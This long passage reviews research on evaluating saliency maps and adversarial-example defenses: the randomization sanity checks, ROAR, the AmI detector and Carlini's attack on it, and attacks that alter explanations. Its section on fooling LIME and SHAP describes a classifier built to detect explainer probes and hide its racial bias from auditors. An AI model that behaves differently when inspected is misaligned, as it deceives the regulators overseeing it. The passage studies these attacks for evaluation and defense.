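They began by showing that two tests rank saliency methods differently. In the first, they blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. They did this on three ImageNet networks, using the first 1,000 validation images according to the 2022 preprint. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP found more influential regions than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. In the randomization test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three.

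Noise accounts for part of this. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. When two maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero, which the test treats as ideal. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the test cannot separate their dependence on the weights from their noisiness.

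The other part concerns the network itself, which can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the randomized upper layers. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on that pixel, so a faithful map has to leave it dark before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 five times. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers, but not grass or the surface of a lake.

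Strong features also tend to stay strong after randomization. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, one ten times stronger than the other. By a theorem from Binder and colleagues, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution at least matches it only about 3% of the time. Skip connections in ResNets preserve even more, because they add a layer's input to its output. After randomizing one late layer of a ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that its 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones. Because the network had changed only in part, a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

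These arguments are strongest when only some layers are random. Once every layer is random, no trained φ remains. The 2018 experiments included that case, but the evidence from it is weaker than it first appeared, because Guided Backpropagation maps change when the code is correct. The better evidence against Guided Backpropagation comes from tests without random weights, such as Nie and colleagues' comparison of maps for different classes. The method's insensitivity to the class may also explain its success in the blurring test. In a photograph of a single object, the object's outline is important to the network whichever class the user asks about.

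Binder and colleagues accept the principle that an explanation should change when the model's behavior changes. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods. They see no practical use for testing a network that nobody would deploy. Debugging is a plausible use, however, because weights can fail to load and training can go wrong.

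### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström and coauthors kept the weight randomization but changed how the test measures the result. They presented these fixes in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and then in a longer study, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024).

Their Smooth test averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing trained and random networks, which reduces the advantage a method gets from producing noisy maps. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up. As expected, gradient-based methods scored worse than before, while Guided Backpropagation's score barely changed. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging 50 copies removes most of the noise, then noise explains only a small part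 of the differences between methods.

Their Efficient test does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative increase after all layers have become random, (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with e the original map and ê the new one. If 90% of the scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization spreads them evenly over the two bins, it rises to 0.69, an increase of 113%. Hedström and colleagues reason that a map of a random network should contain less information and therefore look more disordered.

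This test placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the order in 2018. However, it uses histograms, which do not record where the scores are, so a map that moved all its importance from a dog to the grass behind it could get a result of zero. In some settings, GradCAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP even ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves are. They disturbed inputs and weights a little, which should leave a test's results stable, and then a lot, which should change them, and combined the outcomes into a reliability score with a maximum of 1. In 16 comparisons across four combinations of network and dataset, the Efficient test scored highest in nine, the Smooth test in seven, and the original test in none. No version scored above 0.74, and many of the differences were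 within the statistical variation.

The saliency maps from all ten methods in the study changed to some degree when the weights became random. Binder and colleagues, who criticize the test, recommend a yes-or-no standard. All ten methods pass by that standard, including Guided Backpropagation, so the test no longer excludes any of them.

### Removing the marked pixels and retraining

A map can depend on every weight in a network and still highlight the wrong pixels. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested for this with a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They ranked the pixels in every image of a dataset by a map's scores, replaced a given share of them, highest-ranked first, with a constant value, and trained new networks on the altered images, five for each method and share removed. If the highest-ranked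 pixels were the important ones, the new networks should be much less accurate.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it addresses a weakness of simpler removal tests. A network trained only on intact images may fail on images with holes because the holes are unfamiliar, regardless of what they covered. The benchmark therefore trains a new network on images with holes.

Hooker and colleagues compared each method with removing pixels at random. On ImageNet, a new network still reached about 64% accuracy after they randomly removed 90% of the pixels, so a large loss of pixels alone proves little. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad's ordinary average didn't help either. Only averaging the squares of the noisy maps, or taking their variance, gave clear improvements.

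Later runs on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal, training three networks for each combination. Integrated Gradients did poorly even though it satisfies the axioms its designers set for it, and GradCAM was among the best. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the top 70% of pixels according to Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not lower accuracy.

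But low scores have other possible causes. If two parts of an image carry the same information, removing one doesn't lower accuracy, even if the original network relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone. Removing exactly an object's outline also leaves a gap in the shape of the object, and a new network can learn to recognize that shape.

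The benchmark also seems to favor smooth maps. After GradCAM did well, the 2021 study tested this possibility by smoothing another method's map, which improved that method's results to match GradCAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. It also lists eleven papers, the latest from 2025, that used ROAR to compare saliency methods.

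Guided Backpropagation does well when Binder and colleagues blur pixels without retraining, and badly when Hooker and colleagues remove them and retrain. These results are compatible because blurring measures what an existing network uses, while retraining measures what information is left for a new one. Blurring is therefore more relevant to debugging an existing network, although its results are less certain because the blurred images are unfamiliar to the network.

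### Bugs, shortcuts and X-rays

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested saliency maps as debugging tools, the use considered in the 2018 paper. They deliberately introduced several kinds of faults: backgrounds that matched the label, wrong training labels, partly randomized weights, and test images unlike the training data. The maps could reveal that a model relied on the background, but they did not conclusively identify mislabeled training examples. Methods with a modified backward pass missed faults in the upper layers, in agreement with Sixt and colleagues.

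They also asked people to decide, with the help of saliency maps, whether a model was fit for use. Participants mostly failed to recognize defective models from the maps and relied on the models' predictions instead. A map that changes with the weights helps little if its user doesn't notice the change or can't tell what it means.

When explanations succeeded with backgrounds, the experimenters knew which background to look for. Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim (2022) removed this advantage in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models that verifiably relied on an artificial signal, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps could also suggest that a model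 relied on the signal when it did not.

In medical imaging, users care about location. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps found the abnormality, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar across separately trained networks. Every method failed at least one check.

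The maps were scored on how well they located abnormalities, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a map marks all of the abnormality and nothing else. For collapsed lungs, the maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the abnormality. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to detect it. These low scores make the maps a poor substitute for a system trained to find the abnormality, but they don't prove the maps wrong, because a classifier may rely on something other than the abnormality.

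Five of the eight methods failed the randomization test on the first set of X-rays, but only two failed on the second. So the same method can pass or fail depending on the task, as Yona and Greenfeld had argued from toy examples.

### A mathematical limit

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) proved that some methods can fail at common tasks no matter how carefully someone tests them. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete, meaning the scores add up to a difference in output, and linear, meaning the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

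A model with one input shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose three models all output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2. As x increases past 2, the first model's output rises, the second's stays flat and the third's falls. Completeness requires the same score for all three, f(2) − f(0) = 1, so the score doesn't show whether a slightly larger input would raise or lower the output.

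Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs, provided that the class of possible models is flexible enough, as it is for neural networks. Suppose a user wants to decide from the scores whether a model behaves in one way or another near an input. For any decision rule, they show that in the worst case

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behavior when it is present and specificity the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Random guessing already reaches a sum of 1. The same limit applies to finding spurious features and to advising people on how to change a model's decision about them.

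The result describes the worst case, so Integrated Gradients may still be informative about the models people actually train. The result also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient gives the correct slope in all three examples, though only for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question, then answering it by running the model on suitably altered inputs. In the example, comparing f(2.1) with f(2) is enough.

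## What happened when each field's tools were tried on the other's methods?

Both fields' methods did badly. A simple attack got past a prominent defense built on interpretability, and attackers could alter saliency maps almost at will without changing a network's predictions. Networks trained to resist attacks have clearer gradient maps, though a clear map can still be a poor explanation.

### A defense built on facial features

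In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed AmI, a detector of adversarial examples for face recognition. NeurIPS 2018, where the sanity checks for saliency maps also appeared, selected it as a spotlight paper, as it did about 3% of submissions. Tao and colleagues reasoned that a network should recognize a person by features people can name, such as the eyes and nose, while an adversarial example has to work through neurons nobody can interpret.

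AmI first looks for "witness" neurons tied to the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. For the nose, it pastes other people's noses into a photograph and keeps the neurons whose values change by more than the median for their layer. It then pastes the nose from the photograph into other people's faces and keeps the neurons whose values change by no more than the median. A witness has to pass both tests, which left fewer than 20 per feature in each layer of VGG-Face, a widely used network.

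AmI then runs a second copy of the network, which strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons that have unusually large values. A witness with value v becomes

v′ = (2.15 − e^(−u/β)) · v,

where u measures how far v lies above the minimum, in standard deviations. Tao and colleagues set β to 60. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. At u = 5, for example, the multiplier is 1.23 with β = 60 and 1.78 with β = 5. If the original and altered networks name different people, AmI rejects the image as adversarial.

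Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack, with 100 adversarial examples for each setting. They reported that AmI detected 94% of them on average and raised a false alarm on 9.91% of ordinary photographs. An earlier detector caught 55% and raised false alarms on 23.32%. None of the seven attacks was designed to evade AmI.

A small classifier that saw only the witnesses could tell whether an image contained a given feature, with at least 93.5% accuracy on one dataset. This shows that the witnesses carry information about features such as noses, but not that the network uses them to recognize people. Leaving out the witnesses for one feature usually made little difference to detection, though it raised the false alarm rate to between 18% and 27%. None of the reported variants used randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the detection rate came from interpretability.

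The abstract of Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) is one word, "No." The AmI paper had stated no threat model, so Carlini had to ask for the perturbation budget, which was 0.01, about a third of the usual size.

Carlini's attack picks a wrong identity at random and makes a high-confidence adversarial example against the original network alone. It succeeds if the altered network gives the same wrong identity, and otherwise it tries again. The attack succeeded on every image, after a median of 25 tries, so AmI's detection rate for untargeted attacks was 0%, lower than its false alarm rate on ordinary photographs.

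Carlini describes this attack as unaware of the defense because it never uses AmI to compute an image, though it does use AmI's verdict to decide when to stop. If every try had the same chance of success, a median of 25 tries would mean that about 3% succeed, so AmI would still reject most single attempts. But an attacker who can try 25 times needs only one success. Carlini did not test the harder task of making the network classify the image as one particular person.

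### The re-evaluations of AmI

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, tried to reproduce both papers and found problems with each. With β = 60, AmI detected far fewer adversarial examples than Tao and colleagues had reported. Ma and colleagues could match the published rates only by choosing a different β for each attack. In the table, "patch" and "glasses" attacks add a patch or a pair of glasses to the image. Each targets either the first identity in the network's list or the one after the correct identity. The basic iterative method is FGSM repeated in small steps.

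| Attack | Published detection rate | Reproduced with β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first identity | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next identity | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first identity | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next identity | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the published rates came from tuning β. The exact matches are weak evidence for this, because anyone who can choose a new β for each attack could match many different rates. The sensitivity to β is still a serious problem, because whoever deploys the detector doesn't know which attack will be used and so can't choose β to suit it.

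They also found that AmI with β = 5 detected the examples that had evaded it with β = 60. But an attacker had selected those examples to evade β = 60 and would search for new ones against β = 5, which Ma and colleagues did not test. They also criticized Carlini for counting only missed adversarial examples, which is partly fair because a detector's usefulness also depends on its false alarms.

Two of them returned to the question in a longer paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), which re-evaluates AmI and, despite its title, does not propose a new detector. Ma and Ye used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 images and ran them through AmI with β = 5. The original network still identified 5,385 of the images correctly, so the attack had failed on most of them. AmI caught all 1,320 misidentified images by flagging almost everything, including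 4,948 (92%) of the correctly identified ones.

Ma and Ye's results with β = 60 cover 4,264 images, and only three adversarial examples evaded AmI. The finding that a smaller β defeats Carlini's attack therefore rests on three images and a setting with a very high false alarm rate. AmI's results also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network. Ma and Ye call for evaluations that count both misses and false alarms, and their own counts support this. The re-evaluations correct claims in both earlier papers, but they do not show that AmI works.

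### Changing the map without changing the answer

The randomization test is meant to detect maps that change too little, whereas attacks on explanations are designed to change a map without changing the network's answer.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network and the predicted label fixed and changed only the image, by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. Their attack resembles PGD, but each step makes the saliency map less like the original. It can lower the scores of the top pixels, shift the map's center of mass or concentrate importance in a chosen region. In one photograph, they moved the importance from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

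"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested attacks on three saliency methods, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, using 512 ImageNet photographs. Even random noise of the same size as the attacks left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. The attacks were far more effective than the noise, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

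To change a gradient map, an attacker needs the gradient of the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, when they computed each step, and then tested the finished image on the original network. BPDA uses the same idea against defenses. With the exact derivatives, Ghorbani and colleagues' attack would have made no progress, and the maps would have looked robust for the same reason that thermometer encoding did.

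A two-pixel model shows how a saliency map can change so easily. Let the score be S(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute. At (0.51, 0.50) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0.50, 0.51) it is (0, 1). Each pixel has changed by only 0.01 and the score is 0.51 both times, but all the importance has moved from the first pixel to the second.

Both maps are correct, because at each point only the brighter pixel affects the score. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise attribute the fragility to the network rather than the saliency method, which they say correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images. A gradient map describes only a tiny neighborhood of one image, so it cannot support a general statement such as "the network recognizes trucks by their wheels".

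Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They kept the weights fixed and searched for an image x′, close to the original x, that minimizes

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the saliency map, h* the map they want, g the network's output, and γ the weight given to keeping that output the same. In one example, a picture of a dog got the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically changed by only about 0.001.

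The attack worked on six methods, including the plain gradient, which had passed the randomization test, and Guided Backpropagation, which had failed it. A map can therefore respond too little to the network's later layers and too much to imperceptible changes in the image.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this through curvature. Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. In the two-pixel model, the points with a score of 0.51 form a right-angled corner. The researchers prove that the change in a normalized gradient is at most the largest curvature times the distance traveled along the surface.

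They propose computing the map from a copy of the network that uses softplus instead of ReLU, which rounds off the corners. With their recommended smoothing, the two maps in the example become nearly identical, at about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). They also attacked the smoothed maps directly, as a good evaluation of a defense requires, and found them substantially harder to manipulate. However, a smoothed map explains the smoothed copy, and here it divides the importance almost equally between the pixels even though the actual model responds to only one of them.

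### The same predictions with shifted pixels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, manipulated saliency maps without relying on curvature. They added a constant to the input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The weights and predictions stayed the same.

The earlier linear model with weights (2, −1) gives the image (3, 0) a score of 6 and the gradient-times-input map (6, 0). If 1 is added to both pixels of every image and 1 is subtracted from the model's score, this image becomes (4, 1) and still scores 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, but its map becomes (8, −1). The map now shows the second pixel counting against the class instead of having no effect, although every image keeps its original score.

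On MNIST, Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed identical, but the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros changed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same map after this shift, but not after they added a checkered pattern. They also designed a shift that made the map of a digit show a hand-drawn cat. A person looking at the image could catch this trick, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that it would be much harder to notice in audio or text.

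The test shows that some maps depend on a reference point, or baseline, that the user may not know about. A baseline of zero is black in the first range and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. Stating the baseline removes much of the ambiguity. Guided Backpropagation passed because the weights it uses had not changed, so passing does not make up for its failure in the randomization test.

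### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a model without looking inside it. They query it on many altered copies of an input, called probes, fit a simple linear model to its answers and report the coefficients as the importance of each feature. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that many probes look unlike real data. A dishonest company could exploit this by building a model that behaves differently when someone is probing it:

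e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is a biased model, and ψ is a harmless one that uses only an irrelevant feature. An ordinary classifier was trained on examples of real data and probes to tell them apart.

They tested this on three datasets, which covered criminal defendants, crime in different communities, and credit applicants respectively. For the defendants, f predicted a high risk of reoffending for anyone recorded as African American and a low risk for everyone else. In one example, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 when f was not disguised. The disguise changed that coefficient to 0, and LIME instead gave 0.42 to an invented feature unrelated to race.

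With the disguise, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first in 100% of test cases on two datasets and 91% on the third, and e gave the same answers as f on all the real test cases. SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, and less often when ψ used two irrelevant features. It also changed some real decisions. On the community data, e agreed with f in only 75% of cases, so the disguise had removed some of the bias it was meant to hide.

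Slack and colleagues kept the model's predictions on real cases fixed, exactly for LIME and approximately for SHAP, and changed its predictions on artificial cases. The explanations described the predictions on artificial cases fairly well, but they failed to show how the model treats real people, which is what a regulator wants to know. The model's builder acts like the attacker in an adaptive attack. The attack designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, and neither the LIME attack nor the SHAP attack worked when the classifier could not tell artificial cases from real ones.

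### Why robust training makes gradients easier to read

Adversarial training, the defense whose claim had held up in the 2018 study, also unexpectedly changed how networks' gradients looked. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones.

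Tsipras and colleagues also used gradients to support adversarial training as a defense. Following the gradient of an adversarially trained network far beyond the usual limit on perturbation size turned an image into one that people could recognize as another class. A gradient that produces recognizable images is unlikely to be obfuscated, although Tsipras and colleagues say only that adversarial training does not necessarily obfuscate gradients.

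Their explanation is that robust training stops a network from relying on patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. They illustrate this with a model in which one strong feature, always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. The model also has d weak features, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 and an average that leans toward the label by η. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who changes each feature by 0.06 can reverse the lean, which drops accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

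The first classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 features, while the second's is concentrated on one. The second map is much easier to read, but both maps are faithful. The first classifier uses thousands of weak features, so a cleaner map would misrepresent it. Adversarial training can therefore make maps clearer by changing the network, without making the saliency method more accurate.

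In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why the maps have so few bright pixels. In a linear model, the damage FGSM can do grows with the sum of the absolute weights. Training against FGSM therefore penalizes that sum, which tends to push many weights to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer networks, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited width and a vanishing perturbation budget. Among classifiers that predict equally well, training then favors those with a small average ‖∇f(x)‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, balanced against the network's complexity.

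Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, considered how closely the map resembles the image. They define alignment as

α(x) = |x · ∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖,

which, for an image of fixed length, is largest when the gradient points in the same or the opposite direction as the image. For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias term, this is exactly the distance to the nearest image with a different label. For the image (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a distance of 3, and weights of (3, 4) give the maximum of 5. The most robust linear classifier at an image thus has a gradient that is a copy of the image.

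For deep networks, the relation between robustness and alignment is only approximate. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the size of the gradient instead of PGD, and found that median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet. On MNIST it rose and then leveled off. They warn against equating alignment with interpretability, because black pixels add nothing to x · ∇S even if the network relies on the absence of ink there. Guided Backpropagation maps also resemble the image even in random networks, which is a more general reason for caution.

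The evidence for readability is also limited. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, notes that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualizations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with an independent estimate of the image data's distribution. Their similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell, so more robustness does not always mean a more readable map.

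A readable gradient can even be added to a network without changing any of its predictions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Suppose someone adds c · x to every logit, where x is the input image and c is a drawing of a cat. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each logit now includes the cat, and if c is large enough, the saliency map shows only the cat.

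*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that the gradients of robust classifiers resist such manipulation, because adversarial training depends on them. That is true of the gradient of the loss, but shifting all the logits equally doesn't change the loss, so the added cat would not affect PGD or adversarial training. The cat could therefore appear in maps of a single logit, including those that Etmann and colleagues used to define alignment, but not in the pictures by Tsipras and colleagues, which show the gradient of the loss.

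## What do the two refutations have in common, and where do they differ?

Both 2018 papers offer tests that check how a measurement responds when something else changes, because nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of a large network or knows the correct saliency map for a photograph. The refutations differ mainly in what the designers of the methods had claimed. Defense papers typically claimed a certain accuracy against a certain kind of attacker, so an attack could disprove the claim. Saliency papers rarely claimed anything so definite, and the randomization test could only rule a method out for particular uses.

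### The common form

Suppose someone claims that a measurement m reflects some property of a network. A tester changes the conditions from a to b in a way that must alter this property, then measures again:

if the claim is true, then m(a) ≠ m(b).

If the two results are the same, the claim is false, but it may still be false if they differ, because the measurement could have changed for another reason.

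In a defense evaluation, m is the accuracy that remains under attack, and the claim is that m is close to the true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues describe a case where the true robust accuracy is known in advance. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with a perturbation budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray picture. The classifier then can't tell the images apart, so with ten equally common classes it will be right 10% of the time. If a paper reports 40% accuracy at this budget, the attack has failed, regardless of the network.

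To test a saliency map, the tester randomizes the model's weights and checks whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues describe the test in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output the same. Every explanation method has some, and they are harmless unless they conflict with the task. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network, which is fine for finding edges but makes it useless for debugging the network. Similarly, an attack that follows a zero gradient gives the same result at every perturbation budget, so it can't measure robustness.

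| Claim | What the tester changes | What must follow if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| The attack finds the adversarial examples that exist | Raise the budget to half the pixel range | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing |
| The attack finds the adversarial examples that exist | Let the attacker see the weights | Accuracy does not rise |
| The attack finds the adversarial examples that exist | Remove the defense | The attack succeeds |
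| The map shows what the network learned | Replace the weights with random ones | The map changes |
| The map shows how images relate to their labels | Shuffle the training labels and retrain | The map changes |

The warning signs of obfuscated gradients therefore most closely correspond to the saliency sanity checks. Anyone can look for them without studying how a particular defense works, and finding none does little to prove that the defense works. Carlini and colleagues call several of them "basic sanity tests". They also recommend attacking a copy of the model without its defense (the third row of the table). This test is especially similar to randomizing the weights, because both remove the supposed cause of an effect and check that the effect disappears.

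The refutation of the adversarial defenses rests on the more secure premise. Robust accuracy logically can't rise with the budget, so a measured rise proves that the evaluation contains an error. The saliency map refutation assumes that the map must change when the network is randomized. This is an assumption about the network and the image, and, as Binder and colleagues argue, it can be wrong when the randomization leaves part of the network's behavior intact. An unchanged map therefore proves a fault only together with an argument that the correct map would have changed.

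### Attacks written for one defense

The warning signs only suggest that a defense is flawed. To refute the defenses, Athalye and colleagues studied how each one worked and then wrote attacks against it. The saliency sanity checks include no tests tailored to a particular method. The randomization test is the same for every method, so it takes little work to repeat, but designers also know in advance what their method has to pass.

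Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, designed a method with this goal. It computes gradient times input for every class and compares the results at each pixel. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen class only if that score is positive and the highest of all, or negative and the lowest of all. Otherwise the method sets the score to zero. For example, if a network identifies a digit as a 3, a pixel that scores 5 for "3", 2 for "8" and 1 for "5" keeps its 5. A pixel that scores 3, 4 and 1 for the same classes gets a zero, because its score for "8" is higher than its score for "3".

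In a random network, no class has an advantage, so Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel goes blank with probability 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of classes. Their formula seems to count only wins by the highest score, and also counting wins by the lowest makes the probability about 1 − 2/k. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, either formula gives more than 99%. When they randomized any layer of a VGG-19 network, the map became almost blank, while the trained network's map looked about as good as ordinary gradient times input.

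The competition has a sensible rationale, since a pixel that supports every class equally does little to explain why the network chose one of them. But the method passes largely because the competition erases the maps of random networks, which is weak evidence that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the ones the network uses. In Binder and colleagues' example, random dots score well without depending on the network at all, so a method can pass without explaining the network.

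Defense researchers have the same problem with any fixed list of tests. Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defenses probably exist that satisfy everything on their checklist, and note that some of the strongest defenses, including adversarial training with PGD, do not. But defense researchers can also use adaptive attacks, which a designer can't prepare for because someone writes them only after seeing the finished defense. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning. If the designer changes the defense after seeing the result, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and someone has to write a new one.

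### Stated and unstated claims

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and changes no pixel by more than 0.031. Such a claim also makes clear what would refute it. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a claim of 80% robust accuracy on it is false if the model misclassifies more than 2,000 of them after changes within the claim's limit. Anyone with the model can check each image by measuring the size of the change and running the classifier.

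Carlini and colleagues call falsifiability a defining property of science and consider the threat model part of the defense. Without a threat model, a critic could repaint the whole image and declare the defense broken, and the designer could dismiss any subtler attack as unfair. The threat model also requires the critic to stay within the stated budget.

Adebayo and colleagues had no such promise to test, so they had to supply their own claim that a map used for debugging must depend on the model. They allow that a method that fails the test may still be informative about the network's architecture, and they describe their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Elsewhere in the paper, they state without qualification that some methods are independent of the model, a claim that later work showed to be too strong.

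How much a failure matters depends on the task. Adebayo and colleagues mention a system that uses Guided Backpropagation to help find shadows in ultrasound images. Guided Backpropagation's failed test is a reason to distrust any explanation of the network based on these maps. It doesn't show that the system misses shadows, which a doctor can check by comparing its output with the scan.

The meaning of "explanation" was also unsettled. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call "interpretability" a suitcase word, a term with several meanings. They warn that papers that seem to be in dialogue may be about different concepts. This happened in the dispute over Integrated Gradients, where one side meant the signed scores and the other meant the picture that people see. The method's inventors had stated one exact claim, completeness, which the randomization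 test did not affect.

Defense research has another advantage in that image labels provide a ground truth. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an imperceptible change, so any other label is wrong. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) cites the lack of such a ground truth for saliency maps as one reason they are harder to protect than class labels. The paper also reports that standard adversarial training, which protects the label, did not make the maps robust.

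### One successful attack and many failed ones

A network is robust at an image x with correct label y if

f(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ.

A single perturbation δ that changes the classifier's answer refutes the claim that it is robust on that input, but no number of failed attempts to find one proves the claim. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry between attacking and defending, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none can. One method can also refute the claimed accuracy on a whole test set if it works on enough images.

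Random testing does not make up for this. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker looks for the failing case directly.

A mathematical proof can cover every permitted change to an image at once, but Carlini and colleagues point out that existing proofs usually apply only to particular images, not to new ones that users submit. In 2019, the defenses with proofs also guaranteed far less robustness than the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

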